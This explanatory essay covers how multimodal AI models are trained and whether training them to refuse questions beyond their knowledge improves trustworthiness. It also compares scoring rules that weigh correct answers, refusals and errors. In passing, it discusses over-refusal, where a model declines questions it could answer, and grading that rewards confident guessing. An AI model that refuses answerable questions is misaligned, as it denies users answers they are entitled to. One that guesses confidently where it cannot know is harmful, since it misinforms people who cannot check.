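# Better perception and reasoning, or learning to refuse: what makes a multimodal AI model trustworthy

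## How multimodal models are trained, and the argument that better training is not enough

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Papers also call it an MLLM (multimodal large language model), a VLM (vision-language model) or an LVLM (large vision-language model). The user supplies a photograph, chart or scanned page with a question, and the model writes an answer. Developers now train such models to read documents, solve geometry problems from a diagram and operate software from screenshots.

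Multimodal models often give wrong answers, and these tend to read exactly like right ones. Researchers use the word hallucination for a confident statement that neither the image nor the facts support. Most research on the problem tries to make the models see and reason better. In December 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, pointed out in *Drawing the Line* that every model has limits, and proposed also training models to recognise those limits and decline to answer beyond them. Whether a trustworthy model needs more skill, well-placed refusals or both depends partly on how these models work and are trained.

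### How an image becomes part of the prompt

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image alongside the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same three parts in *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey of step-by-step reasoning in multimodal models, and note that the connector can be as simple as a single linear layer.

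LLaVA-1.5, the open model that Wang and colleagues trained, is a simple example. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes it as a direct bridge between CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and a language model. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is more elaborate. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image vectors into one visual token, and further connectors that feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Later models have changed the order of training more than the components. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video, but it still has a vision encoder that turns each picture into tokens.

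*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that after the connector in Qwen2.5-VL, the language model's context treats image patch vectors the same way as word vectors. The model can therefore draw on the picture, the wording of the question, or what it learned from text during training, and nothing in this architecture makes it prioritize the picture. This means a fluent answer is not evidence that the model used the picture at all.

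### How the answers go wrong

Wang and colleagues show several mistakes by the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. When asked how many suitcases in a photograph have tags, it answered three, but the correct number is four. The picture contained everything needed to answer correctly, and the model misread it.

Another question showed a painting by Malcolm Drummond and offered four names for the sitter. The model chose William Ratcliffe, but the correct answer was Charles Ginner. Better perception alone would not have helped much, because the question requires a fact about art history that the model either lacked or failed to connect with the painting.

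Some questions cannot be answered from the image. If someone shows a model a photograph of an empty kitchen and asks for the breed of the dog, any breed the model names is made up. Wang and colleagues give three reasons a question can be unanswerable: it asks about something that is not in the picture, it rests on a false premise about something that is, or it needs context that no one could infer from the image. Models often answer such questions anyway. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 declined only 9% of the questions labeled "unanswerable" in VizWiz, a dataset of visual questions that blind people asked.

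It isn't always possible to tell whether an error comes from perception or reasoning. When asked which vehicle in a picture holds the most people, the same model named a blue car, but the answer was a train. It may have overlooked the train, or noticed it and compared the vehicles badly. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did markedly better on visual reasoning when researchers gave them more accurate and better structured descriptions of the images. So at least some errors that look like bad reasoning begin with perception.

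### Two meanings of "alignment" and two of "refusal"

The word "alignment" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because it names two different stages of training.

In one sense, alignment means matching the encoder's representation of an image with the language model's representation of text. The Qwen team uses the word this way when it calls the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training "Vision-Language Alignment". In that stage, the team froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition data. It then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more tokens. The first stage is meant to get the parts to work together and has little to do with what a user would want the model to reply.

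The other sense of alignment refers to a later stage of training. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides training into pretraining, instruction tuning (which teaches the model to follow requests) and alignment with human preference, where the model typically learns from pairs of replies that someone has ranked. Wang and colleagues define alignment slightly more broadly, including supervised fine-tuning on better instruction data. Their argument that alignment is not enough concerns this second sense, meaning training after pretraining that makes a model's answers more faithful to the image and better reasoned. It does not address whether the connector works.

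"Refusal" also has two meanings. Many readers will know safety refusal, in which a chatbot declines a dangerous request. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a roadmap for models trained on several kinds of data, treats preference data for safety separately from preference data for reducing hallucination, and it names two datasets, SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, for training models to refuse harmful multimodal instructions. A model that refuses for safety may be able to answer the question. Wang and colleagues want models to refuse harmless questions when they lack the information to answer them.

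Unfortunately, refusing because the model doesn't know the answer can sound identical to refusing because the request is objectionable. Wang and colleagues drew their training refusals from a list of about two dozen stock sentences. Some give the reason, such as "Sorry, I don't know the answer to that." Others are bare apologies, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", and a user who reads one of those after asking about suitcase tags could reasonably wonder what was objectionable about the question.

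### Learning from examples

Developers in this field rely almost entirely on three training methods. Each can be used to improve a model's perception and reasoning or to teach it to refuse, depending on the inputs the developer chooses.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest. Developers collect images and questions together with good answers, and adjust the model's parameters so that those answers become more likely. Write v for the image, x for the question, y for a reply, and π(y | v, x) for the probability that the model gives to that reply. Training then minimises

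−log π(y | v, x)

averaged over the collected examples. For Qwen3-VL the Qwen team used about 1.2 million of them, a third of which were text only. To teach refusal by this method, a developer puts a refusal where the answer would normally go.

Zhu and colleagues liken fine-tuning on worked solutions to cloning an expert's behaviour, and they warn that the model may learn how to produce a solution without learning why it is right. The method is stable, but it can generalise poorly when data are scarce or tasks are very complex. It also trains the model only on what to write, so the loss never includes the wrong answers the model tends to give as examples to avoid.

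### Learning from pairs

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use these pairs to train a separate reward model that predicts which reply people would choose. They then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) combines these two steps into one, and its method, DPO, is now the usual one.

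The derivation is short. Suppose that every reply y has some reward r(y), and that the probability that a person prefers reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the aim is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model π_ref. The best possible model for that aim has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turning this relation round expresses the reward through the model itself:

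r(y) = β · log( π(y | v, x) / π_ref(y | v, x) ) + a term that is the same for every reply to that question

Since people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it. Let h(y) stand for log( π(y | v, x) / π_ref(y | v, x) ), which measures how much more likely training has made a reply than it was at the start. The DPO loss for one pair is

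L = −log σ( β·h(y⁺) − β·h(y⁻) )

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Rafailov and colleagues wrote it for text alone. Yu and colleagues give the version with the image as a further input, and they list more than a dozen multimodal methods that use it.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both values of h are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63, using an illustrative β of 0.1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

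However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even as the preferred reply becomes less likely, provided that the rejected reply's likelihood falls faster. Yu and colleagues describe a variant, mDPO, that adds one term to prevent this and another to stop the model from neglecting the image.

The developer, not the DPO formula, determines which reply counts as preferable. The same loss trains perception if the developer prefers an accurate description to a hallucinated one, and trains the model to decline if the developer prefers a refusal to a wrong answer.

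### Learning from checkable answers

In the third method, the model writes its own replies and a fixed rule scores them, so training needs no example replies to imitate and no ranked pairs. In the basic rule for images, as given in *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. The rule can also give partial credit when an answer can be partly right. For drawing boxes around objects, the paper's reward includes how much the model's boxes overlap the true ones.

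A reward of 0 or 1 leaves open how strongly to reinforce a given reply, since getting an easy question right means less than getting a hard one right. An older algorithm, PPO, deals with this by training a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper solution called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question many times, and the average reward of that group serves as the yardstick. With rewards r₁ to r_G for G replies, the score of reply i, which the literature calls its advantage, is

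Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Take eight replies to one question, of which two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct reply scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, the figures turn round: a correct reply earns only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. Training then makes replies with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with a cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the score depends entirely on how a reply compares with its peers for the same prompt, which is why developers who use GRPO often sample a great many replies. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question. (Its rewards came from a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues combine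 the same group scoring with checkable answers.)

When every reply in a group is wrong, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The Qwen team used a different algorithm, SAPO, for Qwen3-VL, but prepared its data in a way that fits this logic. It had an early version of its largest model answer each multimodal question 16 times and discarded the questions that the model never got right. For each model it trained, it also removed questions which that model got right more than 90% of the time. This filtering makes sense if the aim is to raise accuracy, but it excludes the questions furthest beyond the largest model's ability, so this stage of training gives no practice in handling them, including by refusing to answer.

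The plain reward rule also pushes the model towards answering rather than refusing. It gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right. In the group with two correct replies out of eight, an honest "I don't know" among the other six would score −0.58, and training would make it rarer. Developers can change this by changing the reward.

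### The argument of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues make their case in a few sentences of their introduction. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Work on making multimodal models trustworthy has mainly used alignment training to improve their perception and reasoning.
2. Every model has limits to what it knows and to what it can perceive.
3. Faced with a task beyond those limits, a model is prone to give an inaccurate or misleading answer.
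4. A refusal may not help the user directly, but it does not misinform the user either.
5. Therefore developers should also train models to recognise their limits and to refuse when a question lies beyond them.

Yu and colleagues, writing a few months later, support the opening premise about the research of the time. They say that multimodal alignment methods were originally meant to reduce hallucination, and their examples of alignment's aims include better conversation, safety, reasoning and overall performance, but not refusal for lack of information. Wang and colleagues mention some exceptions, including a few earlier projects that trained multimodal models to decline unanswerable questions and a larger body of work that taught text-only models to say when they don't know. But they found no method that covers both what the picture leaves out and what the particular model cannot see or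 does not know.

Every model clearly has limits, and progress since 2024 has not removed them. In late 2025, the Qwen team compared Qwen3-VL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The best score on SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions about images, was 66.9 out of 100. No model scored above 4 on ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be very hard.

The premise about errors beyond a model's limits describes a tendency that can be measured. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about real-world images, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 59.65% of questions correctly and refused none. The other 40% or so of its answers were all errors, at least by the simple text matching that Wang and colleagues used to mark them. They had not added any instruction that might have discouraged the model from declining. But training produced this tendency and might also alter it, and the conclusion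 relies on that possibility.

A more important claim is that a refusal misinforms nobody. This is true of the question asked, because someone who hears "I don't know" doesn't form a false belief about the suitcases. But if the model would have answered correctly, the refusal deprives the user of a good answer, which is called over-refusal. It may also give the user a false idea of what the model can do. Wang and colleagues assume that users prefer a correct answer to a refusal and a refusal to an error. How large those differences should be is a question about scoring.

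The argument also assumes that a model can learn to tell when it is past its limits, though the introduction leaves this mostly unstated. If it could not, training it to refuse would only make it refuse more often, just as readily on questions it could answer as on those it could not. Wang and colleagues leave the assumption for their experiments to establish.

The paper calls refusal "another effective approach", alongside better alignment training, and nowhere suggests that work on perception and reasoning should stop. Its conclusion is compatible with building a model that sees well and also declines to answer when it cannot see.

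### The case for simply building better models

The opposite view is that the way to make a multimodal model trustworthy is to keep improving it, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and the limits Wang and colleagues describe are not fixed. Refusal is then at most a stopgap. Few developers defend this view explicitly, but where they put their effort implies it.

There is a good case for better training. The Qwen team added training data for reading text in 29 languages that the previous generation did not support, so the newer model may well read a shop sign that the older one could not. The team reports that a mid-sized Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters outperforms the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks. To address particular weaknesses, the team also added special tasks in reading clocks and in counting objects where the obvious guess is wrong.

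Such gains do not always require huge amounts of data. With a few hundred training images, Liu and colleagues raised a model's accuracy at telling closely related categories apart by 24.3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning on the same task lowered it by 4.3 points. A small model with 2 billion parameters improved from 2.7 to 20.7 on a standard measure of how well it detects rare kinds of object. A developer might reasonably ask why they should teach a model to refuse tasks it does badly when a little more training might make it much better at them.

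A model can also search for an answer instead of replying straight away or refusing. The Qwen team trained its models to run a web search when they encounter an unfamiliar person, place or thing, and Liu and colleagues likewise reward models for using search tools well. A model with that ability could look up the sitter in the Drummond painting. Even the unanswerable questions partly support the case for better perception, because a model has to see the kitchen accurately to notice that there is no dog in it. Noticing this would give the model grounds for declining, though it would still need the disposition to act on them.

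Finally, refusal has drawbacks that better perception does not. A model that refuses gives up some correct answers, and Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell with one of their two training methods. They also build their training data from the questions one particular model gets wrong. Training a later model on the same data may make it refuse questions it could answer, so the work has to be repeated for each generation of models.

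Wang and colleagues could grant nearly all of this and reply that models will still have limits, even if better training extends them. Even opponents who accept every premise could doubt that the remaining errors justify the refusals. The dispute is therefore largely about how many errors remain after better training and how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid them.

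## Choosing how to score answers, refusals and errors

Researchers have proposed several ways to weigh the errors a model avoids by refusing against the correct answers it gives up. A model can rank first under one scoring method and last under another.

### Accuracy and guessing

The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Like the plain reward rule in reinforcement learning, it favours guessing, because a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. For example, a model that guesses blindly on 40 multiple-choice questions with four options each can expect to get about ten right and thirty wrong, which gives it ten more points than a model that declines them all.

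Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else, refusing is never a model's best response, whatever it believes about the correct answer. The group, mostly based at OpenAI, also found that nine of ten influential language-model benchmarks grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing a hallucination. Accuracy on GQA, the benchmark on which the smaller LLaVA-1.5 never refused, is also graded 1 or 0.

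The choice of scoring method can affect which model a developer picks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images. On accuracy, o4-mini scored slightly higher, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

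Looking only at accuracy can also make a useful change seem harmful. In the same article, the researchers had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%.

### Why the errors arise in the first place

The 2025 paper also argues that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The argument compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

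error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. Miscalibration, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above that cutoff and how often they occur in the training distribution.

For birthdays, both corrections are small because each person has 364 wrong dates but only two valid responses, the right date and not answering, and because ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell someone's real birthday from the other dates will often write a wrong one. The error rate depends on the share of birthdays that the training text mentions only once, which is a good estimate of the share it never mentions (an idea that goes back to Alan Turing). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

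Other errors have a different cause. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. A better model can fix this kind of mistake. The miscounted suitcase tags probably belong with the letters, and the sitter in Drummond's painting with the birthdays, since no amount of reasoning will supply a name that the model never learned. (The proof allows any kind of prompt, which could include an image, although the paper's own examples are text.)

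Hallucination is not inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated models immediately after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size.

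Later training could therefore teach models to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think it has only partly done so because developers choose data, methods and models using scores that count a refusal as a failure. This is plausible, but their survey of benchmarks shows only that the incentive exists, since they did not compare models developed under different scores.

### Giving credit for the right refusals

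An obvious repair is to reward a refusal when the model really doesn't know the answer. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work on text-only models did this by sorting the test questions into those the model knows and those it doesn't. Each reply then earns

- 1 if the question is known and the answer is correct,
- 1 if the question is unknown and the model refuses,
- 0 otherwise.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, use a close relative of this known/unknown score:

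Truthful Rate = (correct answers + refusals of unknown questions) / all questions

The two scores differ when a model correctly answers a question classed as unknown, perhaps by luck or because it has learned something since. The Truthful Rate credits that answer and the older score does not. Their main advantage is that neither gives credit for over-refusal.

But both require a way to decide which questions the model can answer. Song and colleagues ask the model each question ten times and class the question as known if at least seven answers are right. Lowering the cutoff to five would class fewer questions as unknown, so some refusals that had counted as honest would count as needless.

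The map also differs from model to model. Wang and colleagues object that this makes fair comparison difficult, because two models can refuse the same question in the same words but only one earns a point. A model that knows little also has more opportunities to earn credit by refusing. In the test set of Song and colleagues, 40% of the questions are unknown to the model, so a model that refused everything would get a Truthful Rate of 40%. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored only 47.6% without worked examples in the prompt.

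Fine-tuning on refusals raised the Truthful Rate to 67.1%, while the share of correct answers fell from 45.8% to 34.4%. The remaining 32.9% of replies were either wrong answers or needless refusals. The Truthful Rate treats these as equally bad, but anyone relying on the model's answers would want to know how many there were of each.

### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction, an older field that studies classifiers with the option to abstain, avoids the map by looking only at the questions that a system chose to answer. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, applied it to questions about images. They pair a model that answers with a selection function that decides whether to give the answer or withhold it. The two basic measures are

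coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = errors among the answers given / questions answered

If the selection function withholds answers below a confidence threshold, lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. Researchers can plot risk against coverage, or set a maximum acceptable risk and report the highest coverage possible without exceeding it.

CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models that Whitehead and colleagues tested, scored about 70% on a standard set of questions about photographs. When they used the model's own probabilities to decide which answers to withhold and allowed a risk of 1%, it could answer 6.8% of the questions. A separately trained selection function raised that to 15.6%. A perfect function, withholding only wrong answers, would have raised it to about 66%.

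These models are old and weak by current standards, but comparing two of them bears on whether better perception and reasoning are enough. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, yet at 1% risk it answered a slightly smaller share of questions, 6.8% against 7.5%. Its higher accuracy did not make its probabilities a better guide to which answers to trust.

Risk and coverage are harder to use for ranking models, because a system with lower risk often has lower coverage. Fixing the risk in advance helps only if the chosen confidence threshold produces the same risk on new questions. Whitehead and colleagues found that it roughly did within one dataset, but *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that it does not when the test questions come from a different distribution. A chatbot that answers or declines without reporting its confidence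 also gives only one pair of risk and coverage values, which is not enough to draw a curve.

### Putting a price on an error

Whitehead and colleagues therefore also proposed a single number, Effective Reliability, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. With plain right-or-wrong marking and λ for the penalty, it becomes

S(λ) = share correct − λ × share wrong

A refusal scores zero. The system works like negative marking in exams, which India's JEE and NEET entrance tests use and the American SAT once used.

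The trust score of Wang and colleagues sets λ to 1, so a correct answer counts 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Write Acc for the share of correct answers and RefR for the share of refusals. Everything else is an error, so

trust score = Acc − (1 − Acc − RefR) = 2 × Acc + RefR − 1

The penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, and refusing earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

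p > λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty for errors, the model should always answer. The break-even point is 1/2 at λ = 1, 3/4 at λ = 3, 0.9 at λ = 9 and about 0.99 at λ = 100. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 3/4 threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 article.) To avoid negative marks, an examiner can score errors as zero and give refusals partial credit of λ/(1 + λ), which produces the same ranking of models.

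The Truthful Rate also involves a judgement about how heavily to penalise errors, although its formula includes no explicit penalty. Song and colleagues class a question as known only if the model gets it right at least seven times in ten. Under the rule, that cutoff requires the same caution as an error penalty of about 2.3, and a different cutoff would imply a different penalty.

### Three models and a hundred questions

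An invented example shows how much the scores depend on λ. Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model on the same 100 questions. The first answers every question and gets 70 right. The second refuses 32 questions, of which the first got 10 right and 22 wrong, and otherwise does as well as the first. The third refuses every question. Their scores, in points per 100 questions, are as follows.

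| Version | Correct | Refused | Wrong | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Refuses selectively | 60 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 52 | 36 | −12 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for errors, the version that always answers scores higher. The selective version scores higher once λ passes 0.45, because the penalty it avoids on 22 errors then exceeds the credit it loses on 10 correct answers. By λ = 3, always answering scores worse than never answering. Above λ = 7.5, the selective version also scores below zero. It is right in 60 of the 68 answers it gives, or 88%, while a penalty of 9, for example, requires 90% to avoid a negative score.

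If the 70 questions that the first version got right count as known and the other 30 as unknown, the Truthful Rates are 70%, 82% and 30%. The selective version again scores highest, but these rates don't show that a hospital should use none of the three versions.

The ranking of real models also changes with the penalty for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained versions of a small language model on logic puzzles with different error penalties. The version trained without a penalty scored 0.837 when errors were not penalized and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. A version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 when the penalty was 20. Whitehead and colleagues report that CLIP-ViL, when it always answered, scored 47.7 points per hundred questions at a penalty of 1 and −153 at a penalty of 10. With the trained selection function, it scored 55.5 and 25.9.

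Even strong models can score lower than a model that never answers, which would get zero. Kalai and colleagues tested four of the leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, stating the scoring rule in each question. All four scored below zero when a wrong answer carried a penalty of 3 or 9.

### How well the trust score holds up

A model that refuses every question has a trust score of 0, which ranks it above any model that gives more wrong answers than right ones. This ranking seems correct for someone who has to act on the answers without checking them. Whitehead and colleagues mention people with visual impairments, who often can't verify what a model tells them about a photograph. The ranking seems too harsh for someone who wants suggestions and can check each one in a few seconds.

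More awkwardly, all refusals earn 0, whether or not they were justified. A model is right to decline to name a dog's breed when the photograph shows an empty kitchen, and wrong to decline to count suitcases it could have counted, but it earns the same score for both. The scoring still favours the right behaviour, because the model would lose a point for inventing a breed and misses out on a point by not counting the suitcases. However, a developer can't tell from the total whether the model refused the right questions.

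The equal treatment also lowers the highest possible score on tests with unanswerable questions. If half the questions are unanswerable, a perfect model scores 50 out of 100. If all of them are, it scores 0, the same as a model that refuses every question, answerable or not. Trust scores from different test sets are therefore comparable only if the sets contain similar shares of unanswerable questions.

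According to Wang and colleagues, users prefer correct answers to refusals and refusals to errors, but any error penalty λ above zero fits that order, so it doesn't justify choosing λ = 1. Kalai and colleagues discuss a "net score" with the same values and call it "not uniformly appropriate", though arguably better than accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Under the trust score, a model that is 51% sure of what a scan shows should answer, though few doctors would want it to.

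The right penalty can vary even within one application. As Kalai and colleagues note, inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than making up the capacity limit of a lift. Very high penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. At λ = 100, one correct answer marked wrong cancels the credit for a hundred others. Whitehead and colleagues checked for such mistakes by hand at their highest penalty. The great majority of the penalised answers were wrong, and correcting the rest did not change the ranking of the systems.

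All these scores also force every reply into one of three categories. "Probably three, but one suitcase is partly hidden" could be the most useful reply to the question about tags, but none of the formulas has a category for it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that three categories are better than two.

The strongest argument for the trust score is that evaluators don't have to work out what each model knows. They need only the correct answers and a way to recognise a refusal. The same reply to the same question earns the same points whichever model gives it, and the test remains valid after training changes what a model knows. This makes the score suitable for comparing a model trained to see better with one trained to refuse, whereas a score based on each model's own limits would apply a different standard to each.

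Anyone who knows a model's accuracy (Acc) and refusal rate (RefR) can also replace the arbitrary penalty with another value, λ, and recalculate the score as Acc − λ(1 − Acc − RefR). Developers should therefore publish both figures alongside the trust score. However, the new score describes only the existing model, and a developer who had built it with a higher penalty in mind might have made it more cautious.

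Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty in every test question, so that one model can adapt to any of them. They concede that real users rarely specify how serious an error would be. A simpler improvement for tests that label their unanswerable questions is to report the refusal rate on those questions separately. The labels are the same for every model, so this rate shows whether a model refuses when no answer is possible, and it still requires no map.

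## Finding a model's limits and seeing what it does beyond them

The trust score doesn't require finding out what each model knows, but training a model to refuse usually does. A developer must first choose which questions to pair with refusals, and that choice depends on both the picture and the model.

### Two boundaries

Wang and colleagues distinguish two boundaries. The extrinsic boundary separates what an image contains from what it doesn't. If a photograph shows an empty kitchen, a question about a dog's breed lies beyond this boundary for every model. The intrinsic boundary is the limit of what a particular model knows or can perceive, so it differs between models and changes with training.

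The two boundaries divide questions into three kinds. A model should answer questions that lie within both. It should refuse when it can't make out the detail or lacks the fact needed, but a better model could answer from the picture. Every model should refuse unanswerable questions, which lie beyond the extrinsic boundary.

Wang and colleagues define the extrinsic boundary by what is "explicitly present" in the image. Taken literally, this would make the question about Drummond's painting unanswerable, since the picture doesn't show the man's name. But they treat questions that need outside knowledge as answerable and deliberately include datasets full of them. Their practice better fits a looser definition, in which a question is answerable if the picture and facts about the world together settle the answer. A model that lacks those facts has reached its intrinsic boundary, which more training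 could move.

### Asking the same question ten times

To locate the intrinsic boundary, Wang and colleagues take an existing dataset of questions about images and assume that the pictures are good enough to answer all of them. They then proceed as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A grader compares each reply with the correct answer. Simple text matching comes first, and a language model then rechecks the replies it marked wrong, because a correct answer may use different words.
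3. The share of correct replies becomes the model's confidence on that question.
4. Two thresholds sort the questions into known, mixed and unknown. Wang and colleagues set the upper one at 0.8.

"Confidence" here is a record of how often the model was right, and has nothing to do with how sure it sounds.

The correct answer to the question about suitcase tags is four. If a model answers it ten times and says "three" six times, "four" three times and "five" once, its confidence is 0.3. With a lower threshold of, say, 0.2, the question counts as mixed. Song and colleagues would class it as unknown because they use a single threshold of 0.7.

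Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right. A model that is right 60% of the time in the long run still has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten, which would make the question "known" under a threshold of 0.7. Adding a middle group between known and unknown questions makes the worst mistakes rarer. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, a question that the model gets right half the time has only about a 5% chance of being classed as known, and the same chance of being classed as unknown.

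A model usually, but not always, gets a question right when it has been correctly sorted as "known." In Song and colleagues' test set, 60% of the questions counted as known, but the untrained LLaVA-1.5 answered only 45.8% of the whole set correctly without worked examples. It therefore got at most 76% of the known questions right.

### When the samples mislead

Repeated sampling is most misleading when nobody has the correct answer to compare with. Suppose a model overlooks the suitcase behind a trolley and says "three" ten times out of ten. Someone with the answer key would set its confidence at 0, but someone without it might take the perfect agreement as a sign that the model knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer twice and decline if the answers differed, a method that would miss this error.

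Developers have the answer key while they prepare training data, so they can label the suitcase question correctly. Neither the user nor the model has it when the model replies. A model that makes the same mistake every time may have little internal sign that anything is wrong, so it is probably harder to teach it to decline those questions than ones where its errors vary.

The key doesn't prevent the opposite mistake of treating a lucky habit as knowledge. A model that says "yes" to every yes/no question will get ten out of ten whenever the answer is yes, so the sampling procedure will class those questions as known, though the model may not have used the picture.

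The randomness in the replies also affects which questions count as unknown. Song and colleagues sample at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. Suppose the correct answer is "four", and a model gives it in four of ten replies and spreads the other six over "two", "three", "five" and "six". Its confidence is 0.4, so the question counts as unknown. But if the developer later turns the randomness off, the model will probably give its most likely answer, "four", every time. Training it to refuse this question would remove a correct answer.

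### Missing a detail or missing a fact

A low confidence score doesn't explain why the model fails. A developer needs to know, because sharper vision won't teach a model art history.

Song and colleagues try to isolate missing knowledge by removing questions that a model might get wrong because of poor perception. They start with InfoSeek, a dataset about obscure people, places and things, and have a stronger multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL, inspect each question and its image. They keep a question only if the picture is clear, the recorded answer is precise, and answering takes knowledge rather than simple perception or reading text in the image. This leaves 20,000 questions for training and 3,000 for testing. They argue that a model that fails on one of these questions most likely lacks the fact.

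The filter catches blurred photographs and vague answers, but it relies on what Qwen2.5-VL can perceive, while the model being tested is the older LLaVA-1.5. The two models may not be able to make out the same details. Recognising things also takes both perception and knowledge. If a model can't say when a church in a photograph was built, it may never have learned the date, or it may have learned the date but not recognise the church.

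A developer could tell these cases apart by asking again and naming the church in the question. If the model now gives the right year, it had the fact and failed to connect it with the picture. If it still gets the year wrong, better image processing alone is unlikely to help.

Before training, the models that Song and colleagues tested rarely declined to answer questions they couldn't answer correctly. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 declined about one in 22 of these questions, and the larger version, with 13 billion parameters, declined about one in nine.

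### Making questions that no model can answer

For the extrinsic boundary, Wang and colleagues produce unanswerable questions in two ways. They shuffle images and questions, so that a question about suitcases might be paired with a photograph of a beach. They also have GPT-4o write questions that relate to the picture but rest on a false assumption or need information the picture doesn't contain. GPT-4o then checks each of these against a list of reasons a question can be unanswerable, and the researchers discard any question that fits none of them. They assign all the unanswerable questions a confidence of 0, without sampling.

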